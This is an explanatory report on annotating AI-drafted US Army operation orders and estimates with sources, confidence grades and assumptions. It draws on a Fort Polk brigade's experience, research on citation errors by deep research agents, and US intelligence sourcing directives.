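# Source, Confidence and Assumption Annotations in AI-Drafted Military Orders and Estimates

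## What has to be checked in an AI-drafted order or estimate

Military staffs write documents, called staff products, for commanders who must make decisions and subordinate units that must act. In 2025 and 2026, some US Army staffs used large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in a very large body of existing writing, for part of the drafting. Officers must still check the draft before anyone acts on it. One proposal to make checking easier is to annotate each claim with its source, a statement of confidence and the assumptions it rests on. A claim here is a statement that an officer can check separately from the others. How much the annotations could help depends on what the documents contain and who is responsible for them.

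### The documents and who answers for them

A commander uses an operation order to direct subordinate units to carry out an operation. US and NATO orders share a five-paragraph layout: the situation, the mission, how the units will execute it, how they will stay supplied, and who commands and how they will communicate. The detail goes into annexes. The U.S. Army manual *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), since replaced, has sample formats for 21 annexes, including intelligence, fires, engineers and signal, and lists attachments with the staff officers responsible for them. This division of labour matters for checking because an engineer will notice a wrong bridge rating and a fires officer a wrong target, but few officers would notice both.

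Orders draw on running estimates, which each staff section updates throughout an operation. Doctrine, as quoted in Small Wars Journal, defines a running estimate as a continuous assessment of whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether planned future operations are supportable. The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022) advises an officer with a blank running estimate to start with "the things you think you know": the status of friendly forces, the forces available, tasks and facts. In DVIDS's *Running Estimates*, the Center for Army Lessons Learned complains that staffs often bring their commanders raw data without analysis, so weak estimates predate language models.

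The U.S. Army's *Operational Terms* defines an intelligence estimate as a written or oral appraisal of the available intelligence on a specific situation, made to determine which courses of action are open to the enemy and in what order of probability the enemy will adopt them. The core of the estimate is therefore a ranking of actions the enemy has not yet taken.

Staff officers draft all three documents, with each section writing the part in its field. The section chiefs review their own parts, and the executive officer or chief of staff usually combines them. The commander approves and signs the order. Without that approval the text has no force, even if it looks finished. Civil Air Patrol, the civilian auxiliary of the US Air Force, for example, teaches that an operation plan becomes an operation order when the commander sets an execution time and authorises the mission.

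### Three orders at Fort Polk

In 2026, Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie described for the Modern War Institute at West Point what happens to this routine when a language model writes much of the text. They served on the staff of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade and wrote about its rotation through the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The staff produced three complete brigade operation orders in roughly 23 hours each. That pace kept to the Army's one-third/two-thirds rule, under which a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available planning time, including time spent checking the draft, and leaves the rest to its subordinates.

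When the division's order arrived, an AI tool extracted the tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order, a short notice of what is coming, within an hour. For one of the orders, the lead plans officer then talked through a complex defence at a map for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added detail and a transcription tool recorded them. Thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft in the correct format, generated from the transcript. The tools also built timelines and first drafts of the synchronisation products, and updated them when later changes were made. The brigade did not let the tools devise courses of action, determine the commander's intent, authorise fires, accept risk or sign.

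The captains report that the drafts contained wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (map lines a headquarters uses to control units' advance), control measures with plausible names that did not exist in the original order, and time-distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. They write that any of these errors could have led to fratricide or a missed link-up if a unit had acted on it. They call the danger "hidden confidence", because a wrong paragraph reads as smoothly as a right one. The captains say the section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat the output as validated.

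This is the authors' account of their own staff. It does not give the number of mistakes per order, the number that survived review, or the share of the 23 hours spent on checking, and it does not compare these orders with ones the same officers wrote by hand. The rotation shows that a brigade can work this way and that serious errors turn up in the drafts, but it cannot show how reliable the review was, because the account lists only the errors that somebody found.

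The captains connect the duty to validate with the Defense Department's framework for responsible AI. In their summary, people are to answer for how they use an AI system, and the system is to be reliable, governable and "traceable". Traceability in this sense is a property of the system, and a log of which model ran on which documents would partly provide it. But a section chief who doubted a phase line in the draft would still not know where the line came from. Annotating each claim is an attempt to make individual sentences traceable.

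### Six kinds of statement

Sentences in a staff product look much alike but go wrong in different ways. The excerpt below is an invented example of what a language model might write for a brigade staff. Its six sentences condense material that a real staff would spread over an order and its intelligence annex.

| Label | Statement in the invented excerpt | Kind | What the reviewer has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
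| S1 | An enemy company was reported at Bridge 4 at 1800. | Reported fact | Who reported it, and how old is the report? |
| S2 | Bridge 4 carries 60 tonnes. | Reference fact | Does the current record give this figure for this bridge? |
| S3 | 1st Battalion leaves at 0325 and covers 38 km at 24 km/h in 95 minutes. | Calculation | Are the inputs right, and does the result follow? |
| S4 | The enemy will probably withdraw. | Judgement | What evidence points this way, and what points elsewhere? |
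| S5 | The bridge will be intact at 0500. | Assumption | Does the plan need it, and what happens if it fails? |
| S6 | 1st Battalion seizes the bridge not later than 0500. | Task | Can the battalion do it, may the commander order it, and does it fit the rest? |

A reported fact depends on someone's observation at a particular time. S1, like many such sentences, leaves out the observer, so the reviewer cannot tell whether a patrol counted the vehicles or a villager heard engines. An officer can check the message log for a report with that place, time and unit, but whether the observer was right needs a separate check, because the log cannot show it. By 0500 the report is also eleven hours old, and an enemy company could have moved a long way since then.

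Reference facts, such as a bridge rating, a unit's designation or the name of a phase line, change slowly and are kept in an authoritative record. One look-up is usually enough to check them, provided that the record is current and describes the right object. The figure of 60 tonnes is worth checking because several Western main battle tanks weigh more than that. The invented control measures at Fort Polk were errors in reference facts. They sounded right, but searching the division's order for each name would have exposed them.

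Someone has to redo a calculation to check it. For S3, 38 divided by 24 gives 1.583 hours, or 95 minutes, and 95 minutes after 0325 is 0500. No source document will confirm this result, because it was first calculated in the draft. The staff can look up the inputs, distance and speed, each of which is a separate claim. The distance may be measured in a straight line instead of by road, or the speed may suit trucks by day but not tanks at night.

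Language models have a poor record with this kind of statement. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long war game in May 2025 in which US Army War College staff used Donovan, a planning assistant built on a language model. Donovan had no means of computing a movement time, so it produced a likely-looking answer. It also lacked geospatial reasoning, which made its movement tables even less reliable. Systems have improved since, and one that uses a calculator will get the arithmetic right, but it will still give a precise and wrong arrival time if someone has given it the wrong road. At Fort Polk the times were off by thirty to sixty minutes. In the invented excerpt, a delay of that length would bring 1st Battalion to the bridge between 0530 and 0600 instead of at 0500, the time given in the order.

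S4 is a judgement that infers something no record can yet contain. The reviewer has to examine the evidence and the reasoning, and ask what other conclusions would fit. The outcome will not clearly show whether the judgement was sound, either. "Probably" allows for the enemy staying put, so a company still dug in at dawn would not prove that the judgement was bad when the intelligence officer made it. The most important statements in an intelligence estimate are of this kind, and a reviewer who verified every unit name and grid reference could still pass a poor ranking of the enemy's options.

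S5 is worded as flatly as a forecast, but it is an assumption, which the staff takes as true without proof because planning cannot continue otherwise. If the brigade did not assume the bridge would be standing, it would have to plan another crossing. Nobody can know at the time of writing whether S5 is true, so the useful checks are whether the plan really needs it, whether the commander knows it is an assumption, and what the battalion does if it turns out to be false. A drafting model can easily blur the difference between a forecast and an assumption, since both S4 and S5 use "will" and nothing in the grammar of S5 marks it as an assumption. S4 also makes S5 less likely, because an enemy who withdraws across a bridge has a good reason to destroy it.

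S6 is neither true nor false. It is an instruction, and an instruction fails in other ways.

A task may be infeasible. The arithmetic in S3 is correct and brings the battalion to Bridge 4 at 0500, but S6 requires the battalion to have taken the bridge by then, perhaps from an enemy company. A reviewer who checked only the march time would miss this. A task may also be unauthorised, because the bridge could lie outside the brigade's boundary or the division could have kept the decision to attack it for itself. Finally, a task may conflict with another part of the order. For example, the fires annex might schedule artillery on the bridge at 0455, or a later paragraph might hold 1st Battalion in reserve.

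Sources help only partly with tasks. If the division's order tells the brigade to take Bridge 4, a link to that sentence shows that S6 is authorized, but not that it is feasible. Implied tasks have no such sentence to link to. The U.S. Army manual defines an implied task as one that a unit must perform to accomplish its mission or a specified task, although the higher headquarters' order does not state it. The AI tool at Fort Polk extracted both specified and implied tasks. For an implied task, the best possible annotation is an argument that the unit must perform it.

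The errors on the Fort Polk list cover only some of these six kinds. Unit designations and control measures are reference facts, and the time-distance errors are calculations. A reviewer could find the inverted phase lines by checking a map or the order that set them. The captains report no bad judgements about the enemy and no assumptions presented as fact. The drafts may have contained few of these, since the officers did the tactical thinking themselves and the model mostly formatted it. Or section chiefs may catch the errors they can check against a document and miss the rest. The captains' account doesn't show which explanation is right.

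### Two expectations

Annotations might make checking faster. Reviewers spend much of their time finding what to check a claim against, and they could skip that search if the claim came with its message number, its engineer record or its three inputs. If statements were also labelled by kind, the march time would go to someone who will redo the sum and the bridge rating to the engineer. This fits the Army's general aim for the technology. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, reports that AI at staff level is supposed to cut the time soldiers spend sifting and organising data, while commanders keep the decisions. It also fits the captains' advice that a brigade should name a validator for each class of product before it adopts the tools, since a validator needs something definite to validate.

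Annotations may instead produce unearned trust. People lean on machine output even when they have reason not to. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which a team asked Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. When the players saw the flaw about thirty minutes into play, one of them still answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and mention no annotations on the plan. A list of the resources it assumed might have exposed the gap at once, though tidy references might equally have made that player harder to persuade.

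Annotations also have to be checked, especially when the model that wrote the claim wrote the annotation too. A citation can point to a real document that does not support the sentence, and a confidence label can be a stylistic choice rather than a measure of how likely the claim is to be correct. If reviewers treat the presence of annotations as a sign that the draft is sound, they gain a false sense of traceability and trust the draft more, even though nobody has checked the annotations or the annotations do not support the claims.

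Annotations also make a document longer to read. In *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Thad Weist, an instructor at the Army's Command and General Staff College, describes an exercise in which a language model played the superior headquarters for 61 students. Intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, up from rarely more than three in earlier years. Weist counts the added depth as a gain but warns of long, shallow products and of staff officers who accept them uncritically under time pressure. Annotating each of the six sentences in the Bridge 4 excerpt with a source, a confidence statement and an assumption would add eighteen entries, each of which could be wrong.

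Suppose the model had written that 1st Battalion leaves at 0355 and needs 65 minutes, with the distance (38 km) and speed (24 km/h) beside the claim. Ideally, an officer would do the division and see within seconds that the move takes 95 minutes, half an hour longer than stated. But the officer might instead take the attached inputs as a sign that someone has already done the division, and move on. The review gets shorter either way, so a staff that timed its reviews without counting the errors found could not tell which had happened.

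## Linking each claim to its source

Before a staff can attach sources to a draft, someone has to divide the draft into claims. Sentences are only a rough guide, because one sentence may hold several claims, and a sentence read outside its paragraph may not show which bridge, day or unit it is about. The table below rewords the first three sentences of the Bridge 4 excerpt as six claims that make sense on their own.

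| From | Claim | Where the link should lead |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | A patrol reported an enemy company at Bridge 4 at 1800 on the evening before the attack. | The patrol's message in the log |
| S2 | Bridge 4 carries tracked vehicles of up to 60 tonnes. | The entry for this bridge in the engineer record |
| S3 | 1st Battalion leaves at 0325. | The movement timetable |
| S3 | The road route to Bridge 4 is 38 km long. | The route as measured on the map |
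| S3 | The battalion averages 24 km/h on this route at night. | The staff's planning table for march speeds |
| S3 | At that speed the move takes 95 minutes. | The distance and speed claims, and the calculation |

The new wording identifies the observer, whom S1 did not name, and the type of vehicle, which S2 did not give. Whoever rewords the sentences has to take these details from the message log and the engineer record, or mark them as unknown. A language model might write "a patrol" because patrols often send such reports, and this would introduce an error that was not in the draft.

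Splitting can also go too far. S1 could be split into three claims, about the unit's size, the place and the time, but the reviewer would then open the same message three times to check them.

Researchers who count citation errors have to make the same choice. They usually study deep research agents, programs that search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract single claims from such reports, together with any web addresses each claim cited. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) split reports into sentences and counted a citation at the end of a passage for every uncited sentence before it. Under that rule, a patrol's message number at the end of a paragraph containing S1, S2 and S3 would also count as the source for the bridge rating and the march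 time, although it supports neither. An officer reading the paragraph would have to guess which sentences the citation covers.

### Four ways to attach a source

A model can cite its sources as it writes. Software numbers every sentence in the source documents, and the model reads them together with the question. After each sentence of its answer, the model adds the numbers of the source sentences it is based on. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to also label each link: quotation if the answer repeats the source, compression if it shortens or merges source text, and inference if it draws a conclusion the source does not state. The model first learned the format from answers whose links experts had checked. Training then rewarded it for matching the reference answers in wording and in links, and a link earned credit only if the document, sentence and label were all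 correct.

The labels would show a reviewer whether to compare the wording, for a quotation, or follow the reasoning, for an inference. Wei and colleagues found that models did well on quotations and much worse on inferences. This is a problem for estimates, because judgements such as S4 are inferences and are also the hardest claims to check without help. The model also generates the sentence numbers, as it does the rest of the answer, and this method does not ensure that it relied on the sentences it cites.

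A staff can instead have the model or a search program select the passages before any writing starts, copying them word for word from the documents and assigning a few to each planned sentence. The model is then given only the assigned passages when it writes each sentence, so the citation is known in advance. The model may still add something it learned in training. A poor selection also causes errors that the links won't reveal. If the selection misses a later message that the enemy company has left, the draft will be wrong even though it cites the 1800 report correctly.

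*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for working from copied passages. It examines three open-source systems in which several AI agents share the research and the writing. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one agent copies snippets from single web pages, another writes notes that combine several pages, and an orchestrator writes the report. In the sampled cases, 3.8 per cent of the snippets and 70.8 per cent of the notes were faulty. These figures come from different tests, since a copied snippet can fail only by losing its context. But the study applied the same test it used for the notes to written summaries of single pages in another system, MS-Agent, and only 0.9 per cent failed. The two systems run different models, so the comparison is loose, but combining documents seems to cause many of the faults.

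Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's orchestrator the snippets instead of the notes. On 50 research tasks, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent, and the share of citations relevant to their sentence rose from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent. The standard error on each of the first two figures is about four points, so the true gain in supported sentences could be much smaller.

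A program can also look for sources after the draft is finished. It compares each claim with passages in the documents and attaches the closest match, or uses a language model to identify the sentences that support the claim. This works on any text, including paragraphs that an officer wrote. But the search only looks for passages that fit the claim, and these may not be the ones the claim came from.

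Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested both versions. They recorded a model's answer to a question about a document, looked for the passage behind it, then asked the question again with only that passage to see whether the model gave the same answer. Passages chosen by similarity reproduced the answer in 49 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the collection of documents, even when they made up a tenth of the text. When they asked a model to name the sentences itself, those sentences failed to reproduce the answer in about 26 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 35 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 47 per cent for Gemini 2 Flash, averaged over five collections with 500 questions each. The paper's introduction describes roughly half of such passages as not verifiable, but this fits only the weakest of the three models, all of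 which are now old.

Lin and colleagues turned their test into a method of its own, in which software searches for a short passage that reproduces the answer. Let T be the full text, Q the question and L the model, so that the answer is A = L(T, Q). A passage P taken from T is a "verifiable provenance" if L(P, Q) gives A again, or an answer with the same meaning. It is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. Trying every combination of n sentences would take 2ⁿ attempts, so the program, called BLIP, takes a shorter route:

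1. It cuts the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they match the question and the answer.
2. It gives the model the best block alone, then the best two, and so on until the original answer comes back. A variant starts with all the blocks and keeps halving the range it has to search.
3. It deletes sentences from what remains, singly or in batches that double in size, and keeps every deletion that leaves the answer unchanged.
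4. It repeats the deletions until no single sentence can go.

In tests with GPT-4o mini, the remaining passage averaged between 3 and 11 per cent of the document, and the search cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question. That cost is small for one question, but an order with 300 claims would need 300 questions and 300 searches.

Every passage BLIP returns will reproduce the answer, because the program accepts no others, but the passage may not support the answer. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the question was what year a paper appeared, and one of the passages was an entry in its reference list for a different paper from the same year. The deletions make such mistakes easier to miss. A model asked what Bridge 4 carries can repeat its answer from the words "load limit 60 tonnes" alone, so the program may delete the heading that shows the entry is about Bridge 14. If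 the original answer was wrong, the search will find a passage that reproduces the error.

### Four tests for a citation

A reviewer can apply the same four tests to a link, whichever method produced it. The table lists them in order of the work they usually take, and its examples of failures are all invented.

| Test | A failure in the Bridge 4 draft | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | S1 cites message 212, but the day's log ends at message 188. | Look up the number |
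| Does it support the claim? | S2 cites the engineer record, which gives 60 tonnes for wheeled vehicles and 50 for tracked ones. | Read the passage in context |
| Did the model use it? | The model took S1 from a division summary, and a later search attached a patrol message with the same content. | Check what the model had in front of it, or redraft without the passage |
| Is it current? | S2 cites a survey from March, but engineers measured the bridge again after shelling in May and rated it at 40 tonnes. | Search for later documents about the same bridge |

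The second test, source support, is whether the cited passage, read in context, means the same as the claim. The record in the example contains the right bridge and the number 60, so a reviewer who only glances at it will accept the claim, even though the battalion's tanks would be too heavy for the bridge.

The third test is for faithful citation, which means that the model actually used the source it cites. This matters even if the patrol's message supports S1. Suppose the model took S1 from the division's summary but cited the patrol's message, and the division withdraws the summary at 2200 because the analyst had confused two bridges. An officer who searches the draft for claims that depend on the summary will not find S1. The link also makes the report look like the patrol's own observation when the model was working only from a summary. A log can show that the model was given a document,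 but not that the document affected the draft. Redrafting the paragraph without the document is a better test, although the draft may not change if another document has the same content, even if the model used the one that was removed.

To apply the fourth test, the reviewer has to look beyond the cited document, because a survey from March can't show that a later one exists. For S1, the later document could be a message from 2130. A citation can pass all four tests even if the patrol that supplied the information miscounted the vehicles, since that error is a matter of source reliability.

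### How often citations fail

Invented sources are the best-known failure and the easiest to detect. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten models and agents cited in answer to 100 research questions. They counted an address as invented if it did not open and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of it. By this measure, the rate ranged from 3.0 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent. Between 5 and 18 per cent of addresses did not open, some because a real page had gone offline. Some pages counted as invented may have been real ones that the archive never copied. The paper's abstract gives a total of 53,090 addresses, but those listed for the ten models add up to 23,269.

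A simple check fixes most of this problem. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a small program that tests web addresses, and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of addresses that did not open fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a preliminary trial, a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

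Unsupported claims are a much bigger problem than broken links. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as deep research agents and scored each claim separately against each page it cited. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. The share of cases in which the page supported the claim ranged from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks on a citation will therefore usually find a relevant page, but it may well not contain the cited fact.

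These figures need some caution. A language model did the scoring, after the researchers calibrated it against 50 to 100 of its own judgements, and it counted uncertain cases as failures. The rule that a citation covers all the uncited sentences before it may have added more failures. The paper reports 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3 and 96.7 per cent are possible with 30 questions but not with 130, so each figure may come from a smaller sample.

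Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls the agents could make when searching. With a limit of two, the cited page supported the claim in 79 per cent of cases for GPT-5.4 and 80 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. With a limit of 150, support fell to 17 and 58 per cent, although more than 92 per cent of links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they combine many sources. If the same thing happens with military documents, a staff that gives the model all its documents may get worse citations than one that chooses a few for each paragraph.

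Hirsch and colleagues used a stricter denominator, counting every sentence that needs a citation, whether or not it has one. On 20 research tasks, the citations supported 58.7 per cent of these sentences in AI-Q, 28.5 per cent in MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent in TrajectoryKit. To find where the errors began, they compared each agent's output with its input and sorted the errors into four types. An agent may write something its input does not support, rely on input that had no citation, drop a citation, or keep only some of the citations it needs. In AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 70 per cent of its errors concerned citations and the rest were unsupported statements. The automatic classification matched human classification on 76 per cent of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

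A brigade could easily build the same chain, with one agent summarising messages, another merging the summaries into an estimate and a third writing the order. Each agent would have to pass on the message number for S1. In MS-Agent, final reports sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of a document, which in a headquarters would be like citing a colleague's notebook. TrajectoryKit ran on a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented statistics to real sources. A headquarters that can only run a small model on its closed network should expect results closer to TrajectoryKit's than to those of the best commercial models.

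There is less evidence on whether models use the sources they cite. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, donated by 613 users. They put 1,000 of the users' prompts to models from the same companies, split the answers that involved web searches into single claims, and compared each claim with the pages the search had returned. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 per cent of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 per cent of claims were supported only by pages the model had retrieved but not cited. At least 15 to 20 per cent had no support in any retrieved page, and these claims scored lowest for accuracy. Invented web addresses made up 1 to 2 per cent of citations.

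This method shows which pages contain a claim, but not which page the model used. Some claims that match an uncited page may have come from the model's training. Still, if a large share of an answer rests on documents it does not cite, a reviewer who reads every cited document will see only part of the evidence. None of these studies measured whether the cited information was out of date.

### Losing links in revision

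The failure rates so far describe reports that a model has just written, but staffs revise orders repeatedly. Each update by an AI tool, like those at Fort Polk, could drop or misplace a link that was correct before.

Chen and colleagues asked five deep research agents for a report, gave them simulated user feedback and compared the revised version with the first. The agents made more than 90 per cent of the requested changes, but they also damaged 16 to 28 per cent of the content that had been satisfactory and made the citations worse. Citations deteriorated most with Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. On one set of questions, the cited sources supported 75.3 per cent of the cited claims in its first reports. That figure fell by 67 points after the agent was told to reflect on its report and revise it. Across the three question sets, 68 per cent of the reports it revised in this way contained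 no citations, which probably explains most of the fall. The open model DR Tulu never lost more than 6 points. For OpenAI's agent, support fell by 9 to 20 points even when the feedback concerned only format, such as headings and bullet points.

The researchers tried two remedies, turning the feedback into a detailed list of edits and giving the revision to a separate model. Both reduced the damage to the content, but neither reliably protected the citations. When users asked for a change of content, OpenAI's agent lost 22 points without a remedy, 26 with the list of edits and 30 with the separate model. These agents date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

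Ordinary software can prevent the model from silently changing links that nobody asked it to change. Suppose the brigade moves the attack from 0500 to 0530 and the model changes the battalion's departure from 0325 to 0355. A program can compare the two versions, keep the links on every claim whose wording has not changed, and remove the link from the new departure time until someone connects it to the new timetable. But the program cannot tell when a change elsewhere has made an unchanged sentence wrong.

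### From web pages to a closed set of documents

Most of these rates come from agents searching the open web, and they may not apply to a headquarters working from its own orders, messages and records. Onweller and colleagues expressly exclude systems that cite an organisation's internal documents.

A closed set of documents should do better on some points. The staff can number every document, and software can reject any citation to an unlisted number, so invented sources should almost disappear. Pages do not go offline or sit behind a paywall. The staff can also lock the version of each document, so the reviewer opens the same text the model used.

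Other features of military documents could make support worse. A headquarters may hold an order, several changes to it and a superseded draft, all nearly identical. Much of the content is in tables, map overlays and abbreviations, and the references for two bridges may differ by one digit. The lead planner's spoken explanation was the main source for one of the Fort Polk drafts, so a link could only lead to a transcript, which might contain errors. Implied tasks and calculations have no passage to cite. A message may also go out of date within an hour, unlike most pages cited in a research report.

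The experiments that supplied the documents directly are a better guide here because they avoid the difficulties of the web. In those by Lin and colleagues, the models were given the complete text but still cited passages that were insufficient to support the claim in about a quarter to a half of cases. Limiting a model to a fixed set of documents therefore deals with the first of the four tests, but most of the work of making sure that the cited passages support the claims remains.

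### How much text to cite

A link can lead to a whole document, a paragraph or a single sentence. People can check short passages faster, and designers of citation benchmarks have usually asked for them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, measured the drawbacks of citing short passages. They gave four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, complete documents divided into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models answered 585 questions and cited the blocks by number. Larger blocks contain more evidence, so the researchers compared only statements that cited about the same total amount of text.

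Citation precision was the share of cited blocks with relevant information, and recall measured whether all the cited text together supported the statement. Citation F1, the harmonic mean of the two, was lowest for blocks of one or two sentences and usually highest for blocks of four to eight. The best block size scored 2 to 97 per cent higher than the smallest, with a median of 40 per cent. The correctness of the answers hardly changed with block size.

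The gap was often wider for larger models. When statements cited 16 to 31 sentences, the best block size improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 2 per cent and the 70-billion-parameter model's by 70 per cent. Wang and colleagues think that larger models are better at combining several sentences, and that single-sentence citation hinders this. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, since a block of eight sentences counts as relevant if just one of them is. Recall does not have this bias, because it treats all the cited text as one piece.

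A bridge record illustrates the likely cause. An entry might begin "Bridge 4, surveyed in May", describe the spans, and end "The load limit is 60 tonnes for tracked vehicles." The last sentence contains the figure in S2 but does not name the bridge or give the date. A model that can cite only one sentence has to choose between the one that names the bridge and the one that gives the limit, so a reviewer who follows the link sees only half the evidence. Fixed-length blocks would not suit every military document either, since a patrol's message may be only three lines long and a table has no sentences.

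The model and the reader can work with passages of different lengths. The model can cite a complete message or one entry in a record, and the software can highlight the words that match the claim. For S2, the link would open the whole entry for Bridge 4, including its heading and survey date, with the load limit highlighted.

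## Grading sources and stating confidence

A link from S1 to the patrol's message shows a reviewer that the patrol reported an enemy company at Bridge 4. The reviewer still needs to know how often this patrol is right and how likely this report is to be true. NATO forces grade the two separately, with a letter for the source and a number for the report, in a system often called the Admiralty code.

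| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

If a patrol with a good record reports tanks where no road could carry them, its report might get B4. If an unknown villager describes something a drone has also filmed, that report might get F1. On a single scale, both reports could land near the middle, and the reviewer would not see that the patrol's report needs another look while the villager's already has support.

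F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for judging, so software that turns the grades into a ranking should not put F below E. The number can also go out of date, because a report can be graded 1 only after other sources confirm it. The words have no percentages attached, so one officer may call a source "fairly reliable" when another would call it "usually reliable".

US intelligence agencies have had this trouble with a scale of only three levels of confidence, high, moderate and low. In a 2019 paper, released in 2024, the National Intelligence University reports that most agencies agreed on the three levels but not on the criteria for them. All gave the most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most products. A staff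 that uses the twelve grades of the Admiralty code should expect similar differences between its sections, unless the sections have agreed on examples of each grade.

A language model can put a grade such as B2 beside any sentence, but the letter depends on the source's past reports, which the model has probably never seen. Software should therefore copy the grade from the original message. The grade applies only to what that message says. If a patrol wrote "possible company" and the draft says "company", the draft attaches B2 to a claim the patrol never made.

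### What US analysts have to state

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for their analysis in numbered directives. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers likelihood, confidence and assumptions. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citations. ODNI reapproved Directive 203 in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*, and its official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes both directives.

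Under Directive 206, analysts add a numbered endnote whenever a judgement or confidence level depends on a source. The endnote gives the originator, date, classification and an identifier for finding the document. It should lead to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. Analysts also briefly describe the source's quality in prose, taken from the source document if it is an intelligence report. If they change that description substantially, they have to say so and explain why. For S1 the description might read "The patrol watched from 900 metres for ten minutes in failing light", which would give a reviewer more information than B2 does. ODNI also strongly encourages an overall summary of the sources, including which conflict and which "meaningfully" corroborate each other.

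Directive 203 has two rows of likelihood terms with the same percentages. Analysts are to choose one row, and a product that mixes terms from both must include a disclaimer.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
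| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Probably" in S4 therefore means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent, if the author was using the scale. Many authors may not use it. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that "a tiny percentage" of them used the framework. The same writer takes "quite unlikely" to mean less than 30 per cent of the time, which matches none of the bands in the table. An annotation should give the percentages along with the word, because a reader cannot tell from "probably" alone whether the author was using the scale.

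Analytic confidence is a separate statement about the basis for the judgement: the logic, the amount and quality of the evidence, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must also explain what makes them uncertain. They must distinguish assumptions from reported information and from judgements, and state an assumption explicitly when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain what happens to the judgement if an assumption is wrong. S5 does not currently meet the rule on assumptions.

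These directives cover intelligence products, so they would apply more readily to an estimate than to an order. Directive 206 is narrower still, applying only to types of product that the agencies have put on a central list. It also makes an exception for urgent work, and its examples include unit-level military operations. In such cases, analysts may send out the product without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources within 30 days. Sources added weeks after an attack would help investigators, but they would arrive too late for anyone reviewing the draft beforehand.

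ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Directive 505, requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Agencies must keep inputs and outputs traceable "to the maximum extent practicable" and design their AI so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. The people who use the output remain accountable for it. The directive exempts AI supplied by a parent department if it is not used for intelligence purposes and does not run on intelligence networks. This exemption could cover a Defense Department tool for drafting orders.

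The most detailed rules on citing a model are in a standard for open-source and commercial information that ODNI signed in December 2024. Federal News Network reports that it covers both generative AI and models that classify data. Pangea Research, a website on open-source research, says the standard requires analysts to cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed, because a different version, prompt or setting can change the result. Pangea Research compares this to describing a human source, with the model's training data corresponding to the source's access and its accuracy rate to the source's reliability. The comparison works for a model that identifies vehicles in satellite images but less well for one that drafts text, because the model that wrote S1 did not observe the bridge.

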